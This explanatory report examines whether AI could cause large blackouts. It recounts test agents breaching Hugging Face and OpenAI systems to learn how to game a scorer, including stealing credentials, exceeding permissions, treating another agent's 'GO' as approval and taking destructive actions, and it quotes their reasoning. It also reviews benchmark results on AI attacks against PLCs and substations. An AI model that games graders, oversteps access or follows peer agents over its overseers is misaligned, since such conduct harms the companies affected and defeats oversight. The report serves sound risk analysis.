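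On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords exposed on the public internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, helped by previously unknown weaknesses. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several server clusters and had obtained some private data. Early that morning a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

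Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an intrusion by autonomous AI agents whose model the company could not identify. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI took longer to notice. From 13 to 19 July its agents turned to the company's internal networks and obtained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and was told they had already been cancelled. Axios reports in *OpenAI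 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

The research cluster ran on Kubernetes, one of the job schedulers that people can use to change a data centre's electricity demand. The agents therefore reached one kind of infrastructure control without permission, though only for that cluster. OpenAI said that its customers' data and the availability of its products were unaffected.

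The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's rate of compromising infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. It also found that its system for monitoring a model's written reasoning, which it had not used in the original tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings need outside confirmation because OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards after the event. If they hold, the July figures greatly overstate how often a customer's agent would do the same.

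### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the weakness. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer, the program that grades the results, would reject a flag obtained by cheating.

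METR concludes that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it. An AI system sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords in general | 66 |
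| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting their target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had more than one reason for the attack. Around 60% were mainly interested in the scorer, and around 30% in solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check this classification closely, and the two motives are often hard to tell apart. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up answers, though it also describes agents that carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. Those beliefs were wrong. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

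Most of the agents whose reasoning METR examined understood that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and when one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea on ethical grounds. These objections seldom changed what the agents did. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

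OpenAI also describes one of the agents hesitating to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. If a utility lets agents act only after approval, its control system therefore has to verify who gave the approval, because an agent's belief that it has permission is weak evidence that it does.

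### An attempt on a water utility

In a campaign from 2025 into 2026, unidentified attackers used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into Mexican government organisations. One target was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, which summarises an analysis by the cybersecurity firms Dragos and Gambit Security, reports that the models helped the attackers explore the office network, write tools and move between systems. Claude recognised a server connected to the utility's SCADA equipment as a potentially critical target without anyone pointing it out, and looked for a way to reach it.

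The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had compromised the control systems. The models mainly sped up the use of methods that were already public, and did not produce new ways to attack industrial equipment.

This case comes closer to physical machinery than the Hugging Face incident does, but it is weaker evidence of what an AI system would do by itself. The attackers had already chosen to break into the utility. Claude pointed out that one server might matter, which a human intruder with some knowledge of OT could also have noticed. With an AI system's help, intruders without this knowledge may now find such a server in a utility's network too.

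### Whether an AI system would have a reason to black out the grid

None of these agents set out to take over electricity supplies, but the argument that a future system might do so is older than today's AI agents. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources unless its designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the general pattern, in which very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. A system that designs medicines and a system that plays chess would both do better with more processors and the electricity to run them, even if neither valued those resources for their own sake.

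Extra resources rarely hurt, because a system can leave them unused. Trying to get them can be costly, however. Suppose an agent has a probability $v_0$ of reaching its goal with the resources it has, and $v_1$ with more. If the attempt to get more leads someone to stop it with probability $q$, the attempt improves its chances only when

$$(1-q)\,v_1 > v_0.$$

With $v_0 = 0.5$, $v_1 = 0.8$ and $q = 0.4$, the left side is 0.48, so the agent does better to keep to what it has. If the task is impossible by permitted means, $v_0$ is zero, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. The inequality leaves out any preference for staying within one's authority, which developers try to give a model through training. It does fit one pattern in the Hugging Face incident, where some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One reasoned, "Our own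 utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Omohundro's argument gives a system a reason to take computing power, which is different from a reason to cause a blackout. As long as a model depended on the grid, as other software does, it would have a strong reason to keep the grid running. A power failure would stop it immediately in a training centre without batteries, and elsewhere once the back-up generators ran out of fuel. The model would also need people to keep producing replacement parts. A system trying to get more electricity would do better to take over idle processors or disguise extra work as an ordinary job.

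This reply is convincing for a system that has long-term goals, understands what it depends on and runs on the grid in question. But a system in Texas could disrupt the European grid without losing its own power, and a system whose task ends in an hour has little reason to protect its power supply for the next day. A system can also damage something it needs by mistake, as the OpenAI agents did when they overloaded the software store they used to communicate and the repair wiped out their messages. Nobody has suggested that they intended this. Dependence on the grid also doesn't prevent accidents like the one with Kiro, or stop a person from using AI to attack a power company.

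The Hugging Face incident gives the argument about resources some support. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed an interest in infrastructure or passwords beyond what their own task required. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their tasks and collected access that might be useful to the group. But it also found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings during an earlier training run, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. The agents may therefore have been repeating a rewarded habit rather than reasoning from a goal to the resources it required. If so, better training could remove the habit. If Omohundro's argument is the explanation, any capable system that pursues a goal hard enough would probably behave similarly.

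The agents were also taking a test that asked them to break into software, so breaking into more software was a smaller step for them than it would be for an agent that forecasts electricity demand. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously as it explored what it could do. METR describes one agent that held a stolen key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's working servers. It refrained because of the ethical risk but kept using other stolen passwords. OpenAI, however, mentions agents that took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

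One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot, a term OpenAI also uses. It is unknown how much worse the agents might have behaved. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that investigations of such incidents examine whether an agent would do something more severe in other circumstances. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question or how the behaviour arose in training, and METR's staff could not run the internal model to check.

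## Whether access to controls gives physical effect

An intruder who wants to overfill a water tank has to enter the pump controller's network and then send the controller a command it accepts. Even then, the tank may not overflow. The controller repeats its control loop, so a false value may last only until the next cycle. If the water does rise, a separate float switch may cut off the pump, or an operator may notice and turn it off by hand.

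Premise 3, that an AI system turns access into physical effect, therefore requires the system to enter a network, command a device, and cause an effect that lasts despite safety devices and human operators. Researchers tested each of these steps in 2026, but none of their tests included operators who were trying to stop the attack.

### Planning an attack and reaching the controls

The easiest thing to test is whether a model can write an attack plan. Frenos, a cybersecurity vendor, gave ten models information about simulated industrial systems, including water and power, and asked how to attack these systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best open-weight model from outside the United States did so in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight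 model in 5.2%.

Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* gives the three leading models a "full success" rate of only 17.9% to 31.9%, presumably by a stricter standard. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. Frenos said the study did not show that models could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested execution as well as planning. One of its simulated networks, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of the model failed to complete the attack. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its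 skill with industrial equipment. A newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%.

AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. The network had no defenders, and AISI did not penalise models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

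In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated company networks that resembled those of offices rather than industrial plants, and added decoys and security software to some of them. The best of six AI systems solved 31.7% of the tasks that began from a foothold inside the network. The agents got past some defences, but they also set off decoys and left signs that a defender could have noticed.

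In the attack on the Monterrey water utility, the attackers tried to cross from the office network to OT. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the wider campaign, most of them scripts written by AI. Within hours of the attackers entering the office network, Claude identified the server that led to OT. It then made many automated attempts to guess the server's password, all of which failed.

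Dragos sells OT security, so its advice that utilities need better monitoring of their OT networks suits its business. It also reports that it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously in real attacks, a conclusion that helps its sales less.

### Getting a device to obey

An attacker who reaches the controls still has to issue commands that the equipment understands. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested this for digital substations, where protection and control devices communicate over a network, by giving five AI models 81 tasks: 30 on reading configuration files, 30 on analysing recorded network traffic, and 21 on interacting with a simulated device. For commands, the researchers checked the device's state instead of relying on the model's report.

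The models did well with files but much worse with live devices, unless they had software designed for substations:

| Model | Live tasks with general tools | Live tasks with substation tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |

Much of the apparent lack of ability was therefore a lack of suitable tools. This offers little lasting protection, because someone only has to write the tools once. Keppler and colleagues also report low success rates on the tasks with the most serious consequences, such as disabling a protective function. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's 98.1% unless the failures came mostly from the other models or from runs without the special tools. The simulated device had no electrical network behind it, so the test could not show whether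 opening a breaker would have cut off anyone's power.

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, tested AI models on real equipment. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with PLCs, a SCADA system, a motor and a robotic arm on a network divided into office, intermediate and production zones. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the company used two models, which it did not name. The operators told the models the network's boundaries and gave them general directions, but no technical documents or expert guidance. In preliminary results, which Booz Allen published on 6 October 2026, the models met their objectives in all eight scenarios.

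A person had to approve each exploit and each action with a physical effect. This approval was a safety measure, not technical help, but it means the models never carried out an attack entirely on their own.

In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. This is the time it took to reach the controls, not the time it would have needed to damage anything. The clearest physical effect came in a different test, where a model found a robotic arm, took administrative control of it and made a controlled movement within minutes.

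In another test, a model took over the control-room display. It had found that one SCADA server had working connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified, and it noted that it could send them commands and "make the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that the model inferred this ability and did not deceive a real operator with false measurements. If a model did deceive operators this way, they would see normal readings and have no reason to step in.

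Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the environment, and other researchers would need to repeat the test to show how widely the results apply. The company also sells protection against such attacks, so it has little reason to pick objectives that the models would probably miss. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 OT security assessments, and ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes a new product that lures attacking AI agents towards decoys. The eight successes also show only what the models can do, not how often they would succeed.

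### Making the effect last

The most detailed evidence on lasting effects comes from *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by university researchers in China and Britain. They connected four real commercial PLCs, running working control programs, to a computer that simulated how water levels and temperatures in tanks and heating systems would respond. This arrangement, called hardware-in-the-loop, let them measure harmful effects without breaking anything.

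Each agent started with a network connection to a PLC, a description of the process and a harmful state to bring about, such as an overheated tank. It could monitor some process readings. It was not told how to communicate with that PLC or which stored values affected the process, and it had an hour and 100 actions to find out. Five models attempted each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, making 240 runs in total. A separate program determined the outcome of every run from recorded data, without using the agents' own claims.

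| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of runs from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 | 79.6% |
| Read valid data from it | 142 | 74.3% |
| Changed any stored value | 141 | 99.3% |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 97.2% |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 | 83.9% |
| Kept it in the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 65.2% |

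Multiplying the shares in the last column gives the overall success rate, 31.3%. The agents failed mostly at the beginning and the end. Once they could read a controller's data, they nearly always changed a value that mattered, but in 62 of those 137 runs they still did not achieve the lasting effect.

The physical process accounts for many of the late failures. With a single tank, 25 of the 34 runs that changed a relevant value kept the level too high for 30 seconds. With four connected tanks, the agent had to keep one tank very full and another about half full at the same time, and only 11 of 33 such runs succeeded. In the heating tasks, agents often pushed the process into a warning state, but the automatic control brought it out of that state before the 30 seconds were over.

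Success rates varied widely between the models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in 5 to 15. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 runs and produced the lasting effect in 38 of them, so the physical process was hardly an obstacle for it.

The results also depended on the combination of model, PLC and process, of which there were 80. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, $p = 75/240$, then the expected numbers of combinations that failed all three times and succeeded all three times would have been

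$$80(1-p)^3 \approx 26 \quad\text{and}\quad 80p^3 \approx 2.4.$$

42 combinations failed every time and 12 succeeded every time. A utility therefore can't take 31.3% as its own risk, which could be close to 0% or 100% depending on its equipment and the attacker's model. For the same reason, an attacker may gain less from repeating a failed attempt than from switching to a better model.

Thirty seconds is a short time for an effect to count as lasting, and a tank that is more than 85% full has not overflowed. But for a power grid, the standard is too strict in one respect, because a breaker can open on a single command and stay open without an attacker having to hold it there against a control program. Whether customers then lose power depends on the rest of the network, and a disturbance at one substation is much smaller than a regional blackout.

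### Defences that slowed or stopped the models

In Booz Allen's tests, firewalls, the separation of network zones and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In another run, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another method or another way in, so most of these measures delayed the attack without ending it. A local-control setting can be stronger if it is a physical switch, because nobody can turn it over the network.

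Unfamiliar equipment also hindered many agents. On each of two PLCs in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, agents obtained valid data in only 12 of 60 runs. But GPT 5.5 succeeded in nine of its 12 runs on one PLC and seven of 12 on the other, so unfamiliarity would be a poor defence. When the researchers replaced the four PLCs with a software version that used one common protocol, agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that utilities restrict who can connect to a controller and check the identity of those who do.

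Their experiment also exposed a weakness in how engineers set safety limits. The single tank's emergency logic responded at 90% full, but the researchers defined anything above 85% as harmful, so nothing intervened between 85% and 90%. In the more complex systems, each measurement could stay below its own emergency limit while the combination was dangerous. Zhou and colleagues suggest protecting against dangerous combinations as well as extreme values. Where the consequences would be serious, they recommend independent safety devices whose settings an intruder can't change through the same connection.

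Information about the process made attacks more effective. In 90 matched runs on two of the PLCs, the researchers gave the agents more detailed readings. Among runs in which an agent changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. Data from a read-only connection could therefore help an intruder who has another way to send commands. The researchers advise utilities to keep detailed monitoring data separate from permission to change settings, and to reject changes that conflict with the current state of the process. They did not test these defences.

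There is some evidence for using decoys. ExecutiveBiz cites Booz Allen's claim that its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95%. The company was testing methods it sells, but the agents in Liu and colleagues' independent tests also set off decoys.

### From a testbed to a working utility

These tests gave the models advantages that an attacker might not have at a real utility. AISI started its models inside the network, and Zhou and colleagues gave theirs a direct connection to the PLC. The PLCBench team had checked in advance that someone with full knowledge of each system could produce the harmful state, and it deliberately left the controllers open to changes. According to Help Net Security, Booz Allen's models relied mostly on the devices' normal commands and on default passwords, which a careful utility would have changed.

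The lack of operators to oppose the agents may matter most. At a working plant, someone might notice an unexplained reading, call a colleague at the site and switch the equipment to manual control. Zhou and colleagues' agents could experiment for an hour without anyone reacting, and the researchers reset the equipment after each run. But a person would struggle to respond within the 30 seconds that counted as success in PLCBench, so automatic protection would have to keep the process safe until someone could.

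Other conditions made the tests harder than a real attack would be. Zhou and colleagues limited the agents to 100 actions, ruled out certain kinds of action and counted a model's refusal to take part as a failure. An attacker could allow more time and use a model that doesn't refuse. AISI found that performance in its simulated networks would probably have kept improving with a larger computing budget. A real attacker might also have an expert to help, or stolen plans of the plant. Even a failed attack can halt operations, Yeniçağ notes, because industrial systems are so sensitive to unexpected messages.

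Better test facilities could remove some of these differences. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a facility that the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate AI models and agents in power systems and other OT.

Some real controllers are already as easy to reach as those in PLCBench. Five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to target Siemens PLCs in the United States. The attackers were looking for controllers that were exposed to the internet and ran outdated software. They could reach such controllers without first breaking through an office network.

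The targeted sectors include water treatment and energy generation and distribution, according to NSA (2026). The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. The warning is therefore evidence that people are using AI to prepare attacks on industrial equipment, but not that an AI system has caused physical damage.

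Attackers have caused such damage without any known help from AI. Help Net Security reports that within six months they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and a loss of water pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Such incidents could become more common if AI models give less skilled people the same abilities, even if no model ever acts alone.

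## How large a blackout an AI-enabled attack could cause

The attacks on water utilities and on the British gas-turbine plant caused damage at the sites the attackers had entered. For the effect to spread beyond one site, as premise 4 states, equipment elsewhere on the grid must fail too. Operators guard against this by keeping enough spare generation and line capacity to survive the sudden loss of any single large generator or line.

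### From one failed site to a regional blackout

According to Energy Central's *Do we still need to worry about a big cyberattack*, an attack on one generator is unlikely to cause more than a local outage of a couple of hours, even at the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest power source in North America. The British case is consistent with this. Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* reports that the plant was relatively minor and its shutdown did little damage.

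Losing two generators at once is more serious. When this happened in Britain in August 2019, around one million people in England and Wales lost power for about two hours, UK Construction Media reported. Relays disconnected most of them by design, which limited the blackout to a small part of the country.

A failure spreads if the remaining equipment is already close to its limits. Suppose that each disconnection causes $r$ further disconnections on average. If $n$ pieces of equipment fail at the start, the expected total is

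$$n(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{n}{1-r} \qquad (r < 1).$$

With $r = 0.1$, ten initial failures become about 11. With $r = 0.9$ they become 100, and if $r$ reaches 1 the sum has no limit. In a real grid $r$ changes as failures occur, because each one adds to the load on the remaining equipment. But the formula shows why the same initial damage can have little effect on one day and cause a disastrous blackout on another.

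Spain and Portugal had a major blackout on 28 April 2025. About 15 gigawatts of generation, close to 60% of Spanish demand, disconnected within seconds, and an estimated 60 million people lost power for roughly ten hours, according to *Nine Days From The Dark* (Walter, 2026). Nobody had attacked the grid. The European association of transmission operators attributed the blackout to a combination of technical factors and successive disconnections of generators. An attacker therefore would not have to disable every power station in a region to black it out, because losing some can cause others to disconnect.

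Ten hours is a short time for such a large blackout. Relays usually disconnect equipment before it burns out, so most of it can restart once operators have re-energised the lines. Repairing physical damage takes much longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that a burnt-out transformer can take years to replace. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of Puerto Rico had no electricity for months. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites damage of $90 billion, or 87% of the island's annual output, but this covers all the storm's damage, not just damage to the grid.

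A rough measure of a blackout's size is the number of people affected multiplied by the hours they spend without power. The Iberian blackout comes to 600 million person-hours. An outage roughly the scale of Hurricane Maria's, with three million people without power for 100 days, comes to 7.2 billion. That is 12 times as large, even though only a twentieth as many people lost power.

Storms also leave most of the country able to help. Unaffected utilities regularly send line crews to a stricken region, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. After an attack on many regions at once, fewer utilities could spare crews, and some might keep them at home in case they were attacked next. It is hard to know how much this would slow repairs. In November 2025 more than 370 organisations took part in GridEx, NERC's rehearsal of a combined cyber and physical attack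 by a hostile state, but according to Walter the exercise did not produce a timeline for restoring power.

### Cyberattacks on grids so far

The first known power cut caused by a cyberattack came in December 2015, when hackers attacked three Ukrainian utilities, cutting power to hundreds of thousands of homes for six hours, according to Allianz Commercial (2026). The usual estimate is 225,000 customers, some of whom got power back within about an hour. A year later, attackers cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour using Industroyer, malware that sends commands to substation equipment. UC Santa Cruz (2024) describes such outages as far less catastrophic than a system collapse, because operators can fix the problem on site and reconnect to the main system.

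Later attacks have reached more machines without causing larger blackouts. On the first day of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a suspected Russian attack on a satellite link cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Power Magazine. The turbines kept running on their local controls.

In late December 2025, attackers entered control and communication systems at several Polish energy sites. Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid* reports that Dragos attributed the attack, with medium confidence, to a Russian state group. FIR Risk's *Three Flags, One Target* lists two combined heat and power plants and a management system for renewable energy among the targets. The attackers used software that erases data, but the national electricity supply was not interrupted.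 ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports the prime minister's statement that Poland had stopped the attack, although the attackers did get into the systems.

A few days later, American cyber operations reportedly disrupted power in Caracas during the capture of Venezuela's president, according to *Cyber Attack News* (2026), a news summary by the security company Xage. Officials said that the effects were deliberately limited and reversible, and that power returned quickly. Briefly's *Energy infrastructure cyberattacks are suddenly in fashion* (2026) partly attributes the different outcomes in Poland and Venezuela to Venezuela's neglected infrastructure.

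Customers reportedly lost power for no more than about six hours in any of these attacks. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts and observes that the damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. But past attacks may understate what a well-equipped state could do in a war, because they reflect attackers' choices as well as their abilities. The Caracas operation, for example, was brief because the attackers wanted it to be.

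### The $100 billion scenario

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, has analysed a far larger attack. Its paper *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines whether people could use AI to cause $100 billion in economic damage through the US grid. Some AI companies treat damage on this scale as a reason for additional safeguards, as GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* explains.

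GovAI estimates that the attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. It calls this four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. The arithmetic supports the claim. A week has 168 hours, so the scenario comes to 16.8 billion person-hours. For Ukraine in 2015, 225,000 customers for six hours gives 1.35 million customer-hours, and

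$$\frac{16.8 \times 10^9}{1.35 \times 10^6} \approx 12{,}400.$$

However, a customer is an account, which often serves a whole household. With 2.5 people per customer, the ratio drops to about 5,000. But six hours was the longest outage, and if the average was three hours, the ratio rises back to about 10,000.

Counting the attack on Caracas might lower the ratio. But if all of the city's roughly three million people had lost power for five hours, the scenario would still be about 1,100 times larger, and the real outage was probably far smaller than that. The scenario is 28 times larger than even the Iberian blackout, mainly because that blackout ended the same day.

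GovAI considers two ways of reaching this scale:

- **Damaging equipment.** The attackers physically damage critical grid equipment, so that power cannot return until utilities have repaired or replaced it.
- **Triggering and sustaining a cascade.** The attackers start a cascading blackout and then prevent operators from ending it.

According to GovAI, the main constraint on a large attack is the operational capacity to coordinate many different skills across dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical step. A group might know how to break into office networks, write malware for substations and predict how a grid fails, but still be unable to do all this at a hundred sites at about the same time. This makes the risk hard to test for. An AI company can measure whether a model can take control of a programmable logic controller (PLC), but a high score would not show that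 the model could organise such a campaign.

An older scenario made a large blackout look easier to cause. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers disabling 50 of almost 700 generators in the northeastern United States, causing a blackout of about four days, Fortune (2015) reported. In the scenario, the blackout affected 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, according to Insurance Journal. The loss would be $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, in which the hackers disabled twice as many generators.

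| Blackout | People | Duration | Person-hours | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 560,000 (225,000 customers) | Up to 6 hours | Up to 3.4 million | – |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 60 million | About 10 hours | 600 million | – |
| Lloyd's scenario | 93 million | About 4 days | 8.9 billion | $243 billion |
| GovAI scenario | 100 million | About a week | 16.8 billion | $100 billion |

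Measured in person-hours, the Lloyd's blackout is about half as large as GovAI's, but it costs more than twice as much. That is $27 per person-hour for Lloyd's and $6 for GovAI. Much of the difference probably comes from indirect losses, which Lloyd's counted for years after the blackout. At the Lloyd's rate, a blackout affecting 93 million people would pass $100 billion in damage after about 40 hours. The difficulty of causing that much damage therefore depends a good deal on how the damage is counted. Even the 40-hour blackout would be over 1,000 times as large as the Ukrainian one.

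The physical side of the Lloyd's scenario is also open to doubt. Losing 50 generators at a bad moment could start a cascade, but the undamaged ones could restart, many of them within a day. A blackout of several days needs another cause, such as operators being afraid to reconnect because they don't know whether the attackers are still in their systems. This is closer to the second of GovAI's two routes, in which the attack involves more than starting the cascade.

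### Why $10 billion may be a more useful threshold

AI companies set thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor threshold for costly safeguards aimed specifically at grid attacks, for two reasons. First, a model that could help people with little skill carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, which the company should already have acted on. Second, the most capable states may be able to carry out the attack without AI. Outside a war, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, so it is unclear how much a better model would add to the risk.

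GovAI says that attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear qualitatively easier and suggests that they may make a better threshold. This is plausible. At GovAI's implied rate of $6 per person-hour without power, $10 billion corresponds to about 1.7 billion person-hours, such as 10 million people for a week or 70 million for a day. The Iberian blackout affected nearly that many people for ten hours. Attackers who started a similar cascade and delayed the recovery until the next day might reach $10 billion without destroying any large equipment. The conversion is rough, because an hour without power costs more once batteries and stocks of food and fuel have run out. A blackout of this size would still not be easy to cause, since it would be hundreds of times larger than the one in Ukraine.

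A state might also prefer a smaller attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack in which a leading cyber power cuts off electricity to about one million American customers during an international crisis. The attackers want to cause billions of dollars in losses and shake public confidence without doing so much damage that the United States would be certain to retaliate. An AI company that watched only for attacks causing $100 billion in damage would miss an attack of this size.

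Some companies already use lower thresholds or different measures. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Magic, another AI developer, looks instead for a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks, which a company can test for before anyone has been harmed.

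### Whether many agents could coordinate the attack

If attackers are limited mainly by how many skilled people they can organise, AI agents might remove that limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI programs could search continuously for weaknesses and coordinate attacks on many targets at once, allowing individuals to cause disruption that previously only governments could. The Hugging Face incident makes this less speculative than it was in 2025, because hundreds of agents joined that attack without a person organising them.

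GovAI's argument is reassuring partly because the states that might be capable of a $100 billion attack have reasons not to carry it out. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that terrorist groups may be more willing, because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less. They have so far lacked the capacity, but if AI agents supplied it, fear of retaliation would protect the grid much less.

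However, the OpenAI agents attacked one company, whose servers had much in common, and the agents could share a method that worked with each other. Grid equipment varies more. In the PLCBench experiment, agents that could manipulate one make of controller often failed with another. An attacker with a hundred agents might therefore have to solve dozens of different problems, and could fail at each one.

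Grid sites that use the same equipment lack the protection that variety gives. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets belonging to several chains, reportedly by exploiting weaknesses in internet-connected controllers. Some units reached 50°C, and stores reported fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* reports no confirmed evidence that the attackers used AI, and cautions that access to one type of controller would not easily give attackers control of a grid. But the case shows that attackers can hit hundreds of sites in one night if they share a weakness.

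Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory, argues that spreading generation over many small sites makes the grid more resilient, because an attacker has to disrupt many more targets. But it also notes that companies called aggregators now control many solar panels and batteries together. If one aggregator's server commands 10,000 batteries, an attacker may need to enter only that server. The German wind turbines likewise lost their monitoring together because they shared a satellite link. The number of targets an attacker must disrupt therefore depends on the number of separate control systems, which can be much smaller than the number of machines.

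People can also operate much of the grid by hand. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between attackers and physical effects, and as a source of resilience during and after an attack. In Ukraine, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. AI agents can't prevent that, however many are running. This protection would be weaker if a hundred substations needed crews on the same night, or if utilities had replaced many of these workers with AI.

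Manual operation makes it particularly hard for attackers to keep a blackout going for a week. Their AI agents would need working networks to reach the utilities' computers, and during Spain's blackout mobile service faded as the batteries in the phone masts ran down. Attackers could leave malware that needs no connection, but it could not adapt to the crews' repairs as an agent could. AI may therefore help more with starting a large blackout than with prolonging it.

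Detection is the most uncertain of the defences. Attackers who want to strike many sites together have to stay hidden in all of them until the chosen moment. If each break-in goes unnoticed with probability $s$, independently of the others, then all $n$ go unnoticed with probability $s^n$. For 100 sites,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95^{100} \approx 0.006.$$

More agents let an attacker enter more sites, but each extra site gives someone another chance to notice the intrusion. Agents that work quickly, though, might need to stay hidden for days instead of months, which would raise $s$.

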